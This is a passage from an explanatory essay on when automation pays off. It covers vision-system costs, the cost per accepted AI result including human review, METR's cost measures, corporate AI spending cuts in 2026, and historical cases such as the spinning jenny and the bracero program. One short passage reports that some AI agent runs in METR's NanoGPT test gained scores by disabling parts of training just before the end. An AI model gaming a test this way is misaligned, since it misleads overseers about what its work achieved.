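One obstacle is that a firm, like the parts manufacturer, may not want to share its pictures with a vendor, especially one that also serves its competitors. Some companies have agreed to pool data, as partners of the chip maker NVIDIA have done for self-driving cars. Government rules on data could make such agreements easier or harder.

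Firms also make different things. O\*NET lists operating equipment such as X-ray and ultrasound machines and interpreting the images as a single task, but software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound scans. A vendor that has to build a separate system for each product loses much of the advantage of scale.

Then the vendor has to find customers. Svanberg and colleagues cite a success rate as low as 20 percent for sales of information technology to large firms, or five pitches for each sale. If a pitch cost $5,000, each new customer would cost $25,000 before any work began, more than a quarter of the $95,000 that the five-baker shop would spend on checking over five years. A Brookings footnote explains that the 88 percent figure includes only the cost of developing the systems, not sales and administration. For small firms, sales and administration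 may be the larger part of the cost.

The 88 percent figure also depends on the assumption that vendors charge competitive prices. Brookings warns that the high cost of building a system could leave a market with only one provider. That provider might set a price that suits its largest customers, and small firms would then keep checking by hand.

Svanberg and colleagues also simulated how quickly sharing might spread. If the amount of work that one system covers grows by 20 percent a year, it increases about sixfold in a decade, and much of the visual work becomes worth automating in that time. At 5 percent a year, it grows by only about 60 percent in a decade, and reaching the full potential takes decades. The growth rates are illustrative, so the simulation is not evidence of which is more likely.

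### How far to trust the estimates

The second estimate is not independent of the first. Four of the five researchers behind the 2024 paper also worked on the 2026 one, which uses the same list of tasks and takes the same engineering project as a guide to costs. These common assumptions partly explain why both papers found a huge effect from sharing.

The two estimates differ by a factor of two for firms acting alone, and partial automation is unlikely to be the reason. It can lower the total slightly, when a firm that would have automated everything settles for 90 percent, but it also brings in firms that would otherwise have automated nothing. Other changes made automation look more expensive. Li and colleagues retrain each system six times a year instead of once, and require it to match a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one. They also collect separate data for every judgment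 within a task, about 20 sets for a truck driver inspecting a vehicle, and spread occupations more thinly across firms, so fewer workers at each firm do any given task. All of these choices are defensible, and it is hard to say which matters most. Since choices like these can move the estimate from 23 to 10.8 percent, it is only a rough guide.

The engineering cost is the weakest input. Both papers take it from the forecasting project mentioned earlier, in which six IBM engineers, each costing $40,000 a month, accounted for about 80 percent of the build cost. Li and colleagues raised the figures by 21.5 percent to reflect growth in technical workers' pay since early 2018, giving $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. They did not account for coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, which can now do some of the work those engineers did.

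Cheaper engineering would mostly affect whether a firm automates at all. In the two-category example, cutting the engineering cost by 90 percent lowers the amount of labor at which automation becomes worthwhile from about $1 million a year to about $190,000. The threshold for choosing the larger system stays at $40 million, because engineering costs the same for both systems.

Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. If training cost a tenth as much, the threshold for adopting any vision system would barely change, but the threshold for the larger system would fall from $40 million to about $5 million. Firms that already use a vision system would automate more of the task, but other firms would have little more reason to adopt one.

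The price of computing has been falling quickly, at least for language models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms and only about 1.3 to better hardware. The hardware figure is close to the 22 percent annual fall that both vision papers assume. Neither vision paper allows for the gain from algorithms, so if vision models have improved in a similar way, both papers probably underestimate how fast the cost of computing falls.

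General-purpose models could cut the build cost further. If a firm can describe a flaw in a sentence and send photographs to a model that can already interpret images, it needs few labeled examples, or none. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would go far, partly because they expected progress in such models to slow. Prices for language models have fallen since then, which suggests that progress in those models has not slowed. The other reason for their doubt, that many workplaces have no cameras and keep their images private, still applies to specialized products.

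Both papers also treat each O\*NET task description as one system. This probably makes automation look too cheap in the shared-service results, since one description may cover dozens of products that each need their own system. Li and colleagues do count separate judgments within a task, but assume that engineering costs the same for 20 of them as for one. Treating each description as one system can also make automation look too expensive. A doctor and a nurse who both read X-rays have separate tasks in O\*NET, though one system might serve both.

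Svanberg and colleagues found that their measures together accounted for 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, states and months from 2010 to 2020, about as much as the best earlier measures of exposure. This is weak support for the cost model, because visual tasks make up 1.6 percent of pay and automating them is unlikely to have caused much unemployment in that decade. The measures more likely reflect something else about these occupations, such as how much of the work is manual.

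Direct evidence on what firms pay would be better, but there is little of it. Radiologists have used commercial vision software for years, yet *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports on a review of 1,879 AI studies in which only 1 percent measured economic outcomes and so met the review's criteria.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined how businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when they connect it to their own software and pay by the amount of text it processes. Businesses used Claude more for tasks that cost more. Computing and mathematical tasks dominated use even though they cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks, and the report concludes that cost plays little part in which tasks businesses automate. This seems to contradict the cost model, but the data cover only the running costs of businesses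 that had already paid to connect Claude to their systems. A bakery that decided against building a system because of the cost would not appear. The finding suggests that running costs are small next to the value of the work, which the vision papers also assume.

### The 2026 prediction in 2026

In the simulation where costs halve every year, half of visual work should be worth automating by now. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check this. The 2026 estimate of 10.8 percent can't show whether costs have fallen, because it takes the old engineering costs and raises them.

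Halving would have required the cost of the full engineering project to fall from $1,765,000 to about $110,000, and its upkeep from $242,840 to about $15,200 a year. With coding agents and general-purpose models, building a system at that price is plausible for common tasks. The upkeep figure is harder to believe, since $15,200 pays for less than one month of an engineer's time at the rates in the 2024 paper, and someone has to notice when the system starts making mistakes and fix it. Even at these prices, a bakery would need ten bakers for automation to pay off.

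The federal survey of AI use does not settle the question either, because it covers every kind of AI and because a firm may take years to automate a task after automation becomes worthwhile.

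## The cost of running an AI system and checking its work

A bakery's vision system costs a great deal before it can check any flour. The developer of a general-purpose language model has already paid the upfront cost and recovers it from millions of customers, so a firm can start with an account and a page of instructions. The firm then pays for each token of input and output. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

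A firm with one clerk pays about the same price per token as a firm with a thousand. Build cost and upkeep in the threshold formula therefore fall toward zero, and the minimum viable scale falls with them, so being small no longer protects a job. Whether the worker keeps the task then depends on the running cost, most of which can be the time other people spend checking the AI's work.

### Cost per accepted result

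The cost per accepted result is everything a firm spends to get a result it can use: computing, retries after failed attempts, and a person's time to review and correct the work. A developer's price list gives only the cost of an attempt.

METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes a simple version that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name cost-of-pass. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so an attempt that costs $1 and works half the time costs $2 per success. That is the whole cost only if the firm can tell for free which attempts worked. Usually somebody has to look, and has to look at the failures too, so

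cost per accepted result = (computing per attempt + review per attempt) / share of attempts accepted

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour at $30. Each attempt by the AI system uses $1 of computing, and checking it takes a person 15 minutes, which costs $7.50. If the first attempt fails, the firm can have the system try again until the reviewer accepts the result, or have the worker do the task by hand.

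| Share of attempts accepted | System tries again | Worker takes over after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.44 | $11.50 |
| 50% | $17.00 | $23.50 |
| 25% | $34.00 | $31.00 |

Either way, the system costs less than the worker as long as the reviewer accepts more than about 28 percent of attempts. At 25 percent, the system would not save money even if computing were free, because four reviews at $7.50 cost $30. The middle column also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A system that misreads an instruction once will often misread it again, and then retrying only adds to the reviewer's work.

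A model that costs more to run can therefore be cheaper to use. With the same review time, a model that costs 10 cents an attempt and passes 60 percent of the time costs $12.67 per accepted result, while one that costs $2 an attempt and passes 90 percent of the time costs $10.56. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, a cheaper run can raise the total bill if it leads to more rework.

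Long tasks are harder to automate profitably. If each hour of work carries a 20 percent risk of a mistake that spoils the result, the system completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 41 percent of four-hour tasks and 17 percent of eight-hour tasks. If computing and review costs grow in proportion to the task's length, an accepted result costs 35 percent of the worker's pay for a one-hour task, 69 percent for a four-hour task and 169 percent for an eight-hour task. Splitting the eight-hour task into one-hour pieces and checking each one would bring the cost back to 35 percent, plus the cost of the time someone spends dividing the work and fitting the pieces together.

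### How much a firm can spend on computing

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, turn the comparison into a rule for adoption. A firm should use AI for a task when

computing cost per hour of work replaced < wage × (1 − review share)

The computing cost here includes retries. The review share is the time people spend reviewing and correcting the work for each accepted result, divided by the time a person would need to do the task.

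If a worker earns $30 an hour and checking the AI's work takes 25 percent of the time the task originally took, using AI saves money only while computing costs less than $22.50 per hour of work replaced. If checking takes 90 percent of the original time, the limit is $3. At 100 percent it is zero, since the worker could have done the task in the time it takes to check it.

The limit is also the most a firm can save. At a review share of 90 percent, a firm would save $3 on every $30 of labor even if computing were free, which may not be worth changing how people work. Reducing the review share raises the limit by a larger percentage when the share is high. Cutting it from 90 to 80 percent doubles the limit to $6, while cutting it from 25 to 15 percent raises the limit by only 13 percent, to $25.50.

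Time spent on rejected attempts counts toward the review share. In the earlier example, each review takes 15 minutes and 80 percent of attempts are accepted, so review takes almost 19 minutes per accepted result. This raises the share to 31 percent and lowers the limit to about $20.60. The rule holds only if the reviewer earns the same as the worker. If the firm needs a $60-an-hour supervisor to check an hour's work in 15 minutes, the review costs $15 and the limit falls from $22.50 to $15.

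Esposito and Zhang use a review share of 20 percent in their simulations, which would put the limit at $24. They chose the 20 percent as a scenario and did not measure it. They also assume that the firm has already connected the AI system to its other software. If it has not, the savings must also cover the cost of connecting it.

### What makes up the bill

In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents wrote practice tasks for training other AI models, and many of the tasks were unusable. Each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the model. A session lasted about 45 minutes, but a usable task took between 202 and 410 minutes, so a firm would pay for roughly four to ten sessions for each one. One model cost 2.3 times as much as another with nearly the same quality score.

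The time people spend waiting for agents to finish is also a cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports an average computing charge of $1.24 per coding task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, on tasks it always solved. Adding the user's waiting time, about six minutes per task valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, raises the cost to $4.62. That waiting cost is reasonable if the user watches the screen, but too high if they do other work in the meantime. The $4.62 excludes the cost of reviewing the work.

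The largest cost in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) was labor, "which no meter records". The researchers ran agents on their own small device, and electricity cost less than a cent per solved task. Before the first usable result on each new type of task, a person had to write an independent check of the answer, set the criteria, and keep records good enough for an audit.

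Building an automatic check is an upfront cost, even when the model itself needed no building. If an engineer spends 20 hours on the check at $71.20 an hour, the average wage of US software developers, it costs $1,424. If the agent then saves $20 per task, the firm breaks even after 72 tasks. A general-purpose model therefore lowers the minimum viable scale but doesn't remove it, at least where the firm needs an automatic check. Without one, a person reviews every result, so the cost of checking grows with the number of tasks.

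*Work Agents* (2026) cites a study, READY, in which agents with similar accuracy needed different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard. This may be because some mistakes are easier to spot than others. A buyer who compares only accuracy and price per token may pick the agent that costs more to supervise.

### Whether agents are getting more expensive

METR gives AI models a set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially, and in December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of reaching them was growing even faster. If a new model handles tasks three times as long for three times the money, its cost relative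 to a person's is unchanged. If it needs ten times the money, it may be able to do tasks that are too expensive to give it.

Ord calculated a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. He took the data from a METR chart showing the horizon each model reaches as its budget per task increases. People appear on the chart as a nearly straight line at about $120 an hour. Models start far cheaper, but at some point extra spending extends their horizons less and less.

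At their most economical points, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but noted that the chart covered few models and that the o3 and GPT-5 prices were estimates based on an older OpenAI model.

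One critic of this estimate examined METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's horizon, estimated their computing cost from the number of tokens, and divided it by the cost of a person doing the same task. For recent frontier models the ratio was about 3 percent, and it had not risen from one generation to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

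The two results differ mainly because Ord used a budget and the critic used actual spending. A model's horizon depends on its results across tasks of many lengths, so a success on a four-hour task can lengthen a horizon of under two hours. The model needs a large budget to finish the four-hour tasks, but it spends only a little of that on most of the others. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore treats every task as if it were one of the most expensive.

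The critic's measure is closer to what a firm would pay, but it is still too low because it leaves out failed runs, which the firm also pays for, and because models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Adding the failures raised the ratio for some OpenAI reasoning models and changed little for most others. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also disputes Ord's conclusion, arguing that a bigger bill for a bigger task does not make AI more expensive relative to people. It acknowledges that some advances, probably including those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on spending far more on computing relative to human cost. Ord's concern still applies to results like these, where a developer pushes a model to its limit.

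Neither calculation includes the cost of review. A two-hour task costs $240 if a person does it at $120 an hour. If computing for one AI attempt costs 3 percent of that, or $7.20, and half of attempts succeed, the firm pays for two attempts on average, or $14.40. If checking each attempt takes half an hour, two checks add $120. The total is $134.40, or 56 percent of the human cost. Doubling the price of computing would raise this total by 11 percent, while halving the review time would cut it by 45 percent.

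In July 2026 METR tried a measure that covers more of the cost, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster, according to interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates.

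METR let agents spend up to $10,000 a run on their own operation and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so a person was the better buy at any budget. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, equal to about 22 hours of a person's time at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The agents had a hard starting point because contributors had already made training more than 20 times faster. The human cost is also very uncertain. Still, the newer models were worth using over a wider range of budgets than the older ones, the opposite of what Ord feared. METR did not test the stronger models released since.

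The test also showed why review is hard to skip. Careful checking found that the older models' apparent gains were random noise. Some runs got good scores by switching off parts of the training just before the end, a trick that would be useless in practice.

### The spending cutbacks of 2026

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios, in *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), that computing cost his team "far beyond the costs of the employees". The remark was widely shared as evidence that people had become cheaper than AI, but Catanzaro's team builds AI models and runs experiments on scarce, expensive chips. According to Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, the team's main complaint was that it wanted more chips. The team needs computing to do its work, as a shipyard needs steel, so hiring more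 researchers would have increased that need. *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) adds that most companies use AI for things like customer support and payroll, where the costs are very different from Nvidia's.

Uber's case is closer to ordinary office work. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer called the costs harder to justify, as Dobson (2026) reports in *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools to the limit would cost $36,000 a year in AI spending, or about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's US engineers. Even at the cap, the tools would pay for themselves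 if they made an engineer about 11 percent more productive.

Other large companies cut back on AI use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta and AT&T capped how much staff could use it, and that Amazon dropped a leaderboard ranking employees by their use. One division of Microsoft ended its licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bellamy (2026) reports in *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers* that one firm's bill had reached $15 million a month.

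It is hard to tell from totals like these whether AI is expensive for the work it does. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave the Associated Press the example of a company paying $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, in O'Brien (2026), *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*. That is $4 million a month, but $200 buys less than three hours of a developer's time at the average US wage, so the tool has to save each developer only three hours a month to pay for itself. The heaviest-spending businesses pay about $7,500 per employee each month, according to figures in Landymore (2026), *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. That would buy about 105 hours of a developer's time.

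### Overuse and cheaper people

Much of the spending had little to do with replacing labor. Several companies rewarded employees for using as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Dobson reports that Meta shut down its leaderboard because of the waste, after it recorded 85,000 employees using more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens each, or over half a billion words, of which no one could have read more than a small fraction. Much of the use was probably agents rereading the same files.

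Such overuse raises the bill, but it is not evidence that a person could have done the same work for less. Sometimes nobody needed the work. "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI," Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings told O'Brien. An unneeded report that costs $5 in tokens is a waste, even if a person would have charged $500 to write it. Companies would have noticed the waste sooner if people had done the work, because few managers would approve $500 for such a report.

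Firms also used expensive models for easy jobs. Wang described users who defaulted to one of Anthropic's most capable models even for writing emails. Switching to a cheaper model can also save a lot of money on difficult work. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test on long AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A firm that pays the higher price for a gain of 0.018 may be overspending, but the cheaper alternative in this comparison is another model, not a human worker.

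The companies responded in ways that fit this reading. They set caps, stopped rewarding consumption and looked for software that sends easy requests to cheap models. None of these reports describes a company handing work back to employees because they cost less than AI, which would have been the clearest sign that the cost of computing had passed the limit in Esposito and Zhang's rule.

A fair test would compare the cost of an accepted result from AI with the cost of one from a person, and the NanoGPT experiment is one of the few that come close. In that experiment, people were cheaper than the older agents at any budget and cheaper than the newer ones at larger budgets. The companies in the news knew how much they had spent on tokens, but not which results they had used or how long employees had taken to check them, so they could not tell whether AI or a person could do a given task more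 cheaply.

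## How wages move the threshold

A firm deciding whether to automate has to compare the cost of a machine with the wages it would save, and wages differ between places and change over time. The same machine can therefore pay for itself in one country and lose money in another.

### The spinning jenny in England, France and India

In the early 1760s, women in Lancashire, England, spun cotton at home on wheels that made one thread at a time. Then James Hargreaves, a local weaver, built the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that let one person spin many threads at once. The usual home model had 24 spindles. By 1788 Britain had about 20,000 jennies. France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state aid, although its government had been promoting the machine since the 1770s.

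The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that French spinners were right not to buy the spinning jenny. He treats the jenny as an investment by a woman working at home. Merchants paid her by the amount she spun, so a faster machine saved her time, and Allen values each day saved at a day's wage. He assumes that a full working year was 250 days and that a typical spinner, who also had a household to run, spun for the equivalent of 100. If the jenny tripled her daily output, she could do the same work in 33 days and save 67. The machine lasted ten years, and yearly repairs cost a tenth of its price.

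| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of 67 days saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly repairs | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Yearly return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

The return is the discount rate at which ten years of savings are worth exactly the price of the machine. Other investments at the time paid about 15 percent, so the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a poor one in France. For India, Allen calculates a return of −5.2 percent, which means that ten years of savings would have recovered about three quarters of the price. The Indian figure is the least certain because Allen had to estimate both the price of a jenny and women's wages. He adjusted the English price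 using an index of capital costs and assumed that women earned half of a male laborer's wage.

Under these assumptions, the return depends only on how many days' wages the jenny costs, and it reaches 15 percent at about 223 days. French wages were lower than English wages, and the machine was more expensive in France. A French spinner on the English wage would have earned just under 15 percent on a French jenny, while one on the French wage would have earned about 22 percent on a jenny at the English price (1,680 sous at the exchange rate Allen uses). The lower price of the machine therefore contributed somewhat more than the higher wage to the jenny's profitability in England.

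The same reasoning applies to an AI model that costs the same everywhere. If checking its output takes a quarter of the original time, a firm paying $30 an hour can spend up to $22.50 on computing per hour of work replaced before automation stops saving money. A firm paying $3 an hour can spend only $2.25.

Some of Allen's inputs are rough. He found prices only for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles, and halved them. He took the repair costs from a hand-spinning machine used in India in the 1950s, and used the same machine to support the ten-year life. He therefore tried a range of values for the spinner's working time and the gain in speed. The return ran from 12 to 59 percent in England and from −22 to 15 percent in France, and England's was higher under every set of assumptions.

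### Objections to the jenny calculation

In Allen's calculation, a spinner buys an expensive jenny and leaves it idle for most of the year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, think she would have kept working 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn. That would spread the jenny's cost over more work, as when one reaper cuts several farms' wheat. On that assumption, the return rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France, and wages no longer explain why the French did not adopt the jenny.

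Their calculation assumes that merchants would keep paying the old price per pound. That is reasonable for the first woman in a village to buy a jenny, but if every spinner tripled her output, the price would probably fall. The earnings of English hand spinners did fall in the 1780s as machines spread.

Allen answered in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), and in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) he accepts that higher output is the more realistic assumption. But he notes that the jenny sped up only one step. Someone still had to card the cotton (brush the raw fibers into loose strands) and wind the finished yarn. By his figures, a pound of yarn took 2.07 days of work, of which spinning took one. The jenny would cut the total to 1.4 days, so a woman who did every step herself would make about 48 percent more yarn, rather than three times as much. That gives a return of roughly 22 percent in England,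 while a French spinner would recover only about half the jenny's price. This supports Allen's conclusion only if the spinner did the carding too. If she could pay a neighbor to do it, she could keep the jenny running for all 100 days, and the French return would be high again.

Gragnolati and colleagues offer their own explanation in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*. They argue that the jenny paid only if sales grew enough to cover its upfront cost, and that for some time only England sold enough. Their argument applies minimum viable scale to a country's market instead of a single firm.

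Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute Allen's wage figures. They collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings, many from the account books of merchants and spinning schools. Most spinners produced less than half a pound of yarn a day, while Allen assumes a full pound. Spinners' pay was low and did not rise sharply in the mid-eighteenth century, so rising wages seem unlikely to have prompted the invention.

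Allen replies that most of these women worked part-time, and that spinning schools and poor-relief schemes had slow workers. He puts a good full-time spinner's earnings at 8 pence a day and a typical part-timer's at 3.2 pence, which he says matches the new records after 1730. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider answer that many spinners worked as close to full-time as they could, since poor women paid by the pound had little reason to stop early. They also show that the price per pound did not rise around 1760. This matters more for the timing of the invention, because merchants would have wanted to cut that price.

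Whether spinners worked full-time matters less for the decision to buy a jenny, because the return Allen calculates depends on a woman's yearly earnings. In England, earnings of about 377 pence a year were enough for a 15 percent return. A spinner paid 3.2 pence a day earned that in 118 days, so a badly paid spinner with steady work could still gain from buying a jenny.

The same calculation weakens Allen's explanation for France. At 9 sous a day, 140 days of spinning a year would have been enough to justify buying a jenny, and a woman who spun all 250 days would have earned a return of about 42 percent. If French spinners worked as much as Humphries and Schneider think many English ones did, low pay does not explain why they did not buy jennies. Allen takes his French wage from the travel writer Arthur Young, and nobody seems to have collected comparable payment records for France. Allen's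 arithmetic is a good guide to how wages affect a purchase, but it doesn't settle the reason for the French choice, and the case that high wages led to the jenny's invention is weaker still.

### When growers lost their workers

The end of the bracero program shows what happens when a government removes low-wage workers. The program ran from 1942 to 1964 and brought Mexican laborers, known as braceros, to work on US farms for a season at a time. At its peak, almost half a million came each year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration greatly raised the wage growers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. Both administrations expected American farm workers to benefit.

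To test this, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state. They measured each state's exposure by the share of its hired seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. That share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas. They then compared changes in farm wages and employment between more and less exposed states, assuming that all states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

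After the bracero program ended, farm wages in a state where braceros had made up 30 percent of seasonal workers should have risen by about 12 percent if growers changed nothing, or about 3 percent if they only bought more of their usual equipment. Clemens and colleagues found no sign that ending the program raised wages or employment, and they could statistically reject the effect expected if growers had not adapted. Officials reported gains at the time, but they looked at affected states without checking whether wages and jobs were following similar trends elsewhere.

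The explanation is that growers adapted. Clemens and colleagues found that they adopted less labor-intensive methods and changed their mix of crops, though they call the evidence on methods suggestive. Their model shows why wages could stay the same. Suppose a crop takes ten workers per 100 acres by hand and four with a machine. A district has 10,000 acres and 700 workers, so if it uses both methods, 5,000 acres are worked by hand and 5,000 by machine. When 210 workers leave, growers can still farm all the land by cutting the hand-worked area to 1,500 acres and using machines on the rest. The wage does not rise, because any rise would make the machine cheaper on the acres still worked by hand.

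When no machine existed for a crop, growers could not replace workers with one. The model predicts that they would grow less of the crop and that wages would rise, but only until planting something else or leaving the land empty became more profitable. Either way, the remaining workers had less bargaining power than the government expected.

### British hand car washes

In Britain, cheap labor shifted car washing back to hand work, even though filling stations had already installed machines. Citing the Petrol Retailers Association, Green Flag's *Automatic car washes dying out as the hand car wash cleans up* reports that the number of automatic washes halved in the 15 years after 2000. A press report reproduced in *contextual research car washes* (2017) gives the association's figures that hand washes employed up to 30,000 people and did about 70 percent of retail washes.

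The trend then reversed. The number of hand washes fell from possibly 20,000 before the pandemic to between 5,000 and 6,000 afterward, according to Car Wash Association figures in Forecourt Trader's *Focus on Car Wash & Valeting*. During the lockdowns, more than half of Britain's 5,350 independent forecourt operators and specialist car wash companies had automatic washes, according to Tyrepress' *Automated car washes can stay open during lockdown*. One Scottish operator bought a new machine and told Forecourt Trader that revenue was improving as hand washes declined.

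These counts come from trade groups whose members own the machines and compete with hand washes, and the counts aren't very consistent with each other. With 30,000 people at 20,000 sites, the average site would have had only one and a half workers. The direction of change is more believable than any of the totals.

Labor rarely displaces a machine that someone has already paid for. The owner will keep using it as long as each wash brings in more than its running cost, so a competitor has to charge very little to drive it out. But losing customers raises the full cost of each wash. If an automatic wash costs £20,000 a year to own and £1 to run per car, a wash costs £3 at 10,000 cars a year and £5 at 5,000. An owner who has lost half the customers may keep the old machine running but has little reason to replace it when it wears out. Fifteen years is long enough for many machines to wear out.

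Some hand washes were cheap because they broke the law. The petrol retailers said that many paid no taxes, National Insurance (the British payroll contribution) or business rates, which cost the government at least £200 million a year, or about £6,700 for each of 30,000 workers. Auto Express' *Government rejects calls for car wash licencing scheme* describes reports of foreign workers whose employers took their passports and held them in debt until they paid off inflated travel costs. The retailers had a commercial interest in these complaints, but the government's Director of Labour Market Enforcement also warned that hand car washes were at risk of breaking many laws, including those on modern slavery, according to *Responsible Car Wash Scheme* from the GLAA, Britain's labor-abuse authority. Reliable figures for hourly pay are hard to find in a trade that often pays in cash.

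The government refused to license hand washes, and in 2018 industry groups and public agencies launched a voluntary scheme instead. Abuse continued, and in 2023 a third of the reports that the public sent through a car wash safety app raised serious concerns about modern slavery and exploitation, according to the Petrol Retailers Association's *PRA Responds to Road Fuel Quarterly Update Report*. How much enforcement contributed to the decline in hand washes is hard to tell, since the pandemic also closed many businesses. Some drivers may have preferred a hand wash for reasons other than price.

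### How displaced workers lower the threshold wage

Wages can also fall without any lawbreaking, when people who lose their jobs to machines look for work elsewhere. This may have happened to English spinners. Women spinning full-time earned 8 to 10 pence a day before the late 1780s, when Young found them earning 6.25 pence. Allen suggests that cotton spinners displaced by machines may have moved into wool and pushed down pay there.

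Lower wages made the jenny less attractive. Allen's formula gives a return of about 61 percent at a wage of 9 pence a day and 38 percent at 6.25 pence, which was still far above what other investments paid. The wage would have had to fall to about 3.8 pence before a spinner could do better by keeping her wheel, and by then larger workshop jennies were already driving home spinners out of business.

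When the machine's advantage is smaller, a fall in pay can save jobs. Suppose a machine does a job as well as a person for $20 per hour of work replaced, with every cost included. If the employer spends $1.45 on total compensation for each dollar of wages, a worker is cheaper than the machine at any wage below $13.79. At a wage of $16, the firm saves money by automating. If people displaced from other jobs compete for the work and push the wage down to $13, the firm keeps its staff, but those workers can't earn much more than $13.79 unless the machine becomes more expensive. If the machine's cost falls to $15, that limit falls to $10.34.

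In the farm model, new workers don't always push pay down further. While both methods are in use, extra workers can take over acres from the machines at the same wage, much as hand washers took over from the rollers. Pay falls below that level only when there are no machines left to displace, because employers then need to find more work for people and each additional worker is worth less to them.

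Some firms will not respond to lower wages. A firm that already owns a working machine compares the worker's wage with only the cost of running the machine, so the wage has to fall much further to bring the job back. A general fall in wages also makes machines cheaper, because wages are part of the cost of building them. Allen's price index gives labor and materials equal weight, so a 10 percent fall in wages lowers the price of a machine by about 5 percent if the price of materials stays the same. But an imported machine or a subscription to foreign software gets no cheaper when local wages fall.

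A minimum wage limits how far pay can fall to compete with a machine. At a minimum of $12 an hour, a worker costs the employer $17.40. The job is safe if the machine costs $20, but if it costs $15 the firm automates, even though some people might have taken the job at $10. A minimum wage can also raise pay without costing jobs if employers had been paying less than they could afford. Humphries and Schneider suspect that the merchants who employed spinners did this, and cite the yarn makers of Suffolk, who agreed on rates at an annual meeting. A legal minimum just below the machine's cost would have reduced that advantage.

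The cost of benefits matters too. If the government paid for health insurance out of general taxes and the employer's cost fell from $1.45 to $1.20 per dollar of wages, workers could earn up to $16.67 before a $20 machine became cheaper. A car wash that evades payroll taxes also lowers its labor costs, though illegally, and the owner may keep most of the savings.

A labor shortage raises pay only until a machine becomes worth buying, as the farm workers who stayed after 1964 found. If no machine can do the work, pay can keep rising until customers stop buying the product or the grower plants another crop.

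## Service jobs that stayed human, and why

US telephone companies took almost 90 years to replace the operators who connected calls, although a machine for the job existed from 1889. Walmart and Starbucks removed machines they had installed. Wages and machine prices explain only part of these decisions.

### Telephone operators

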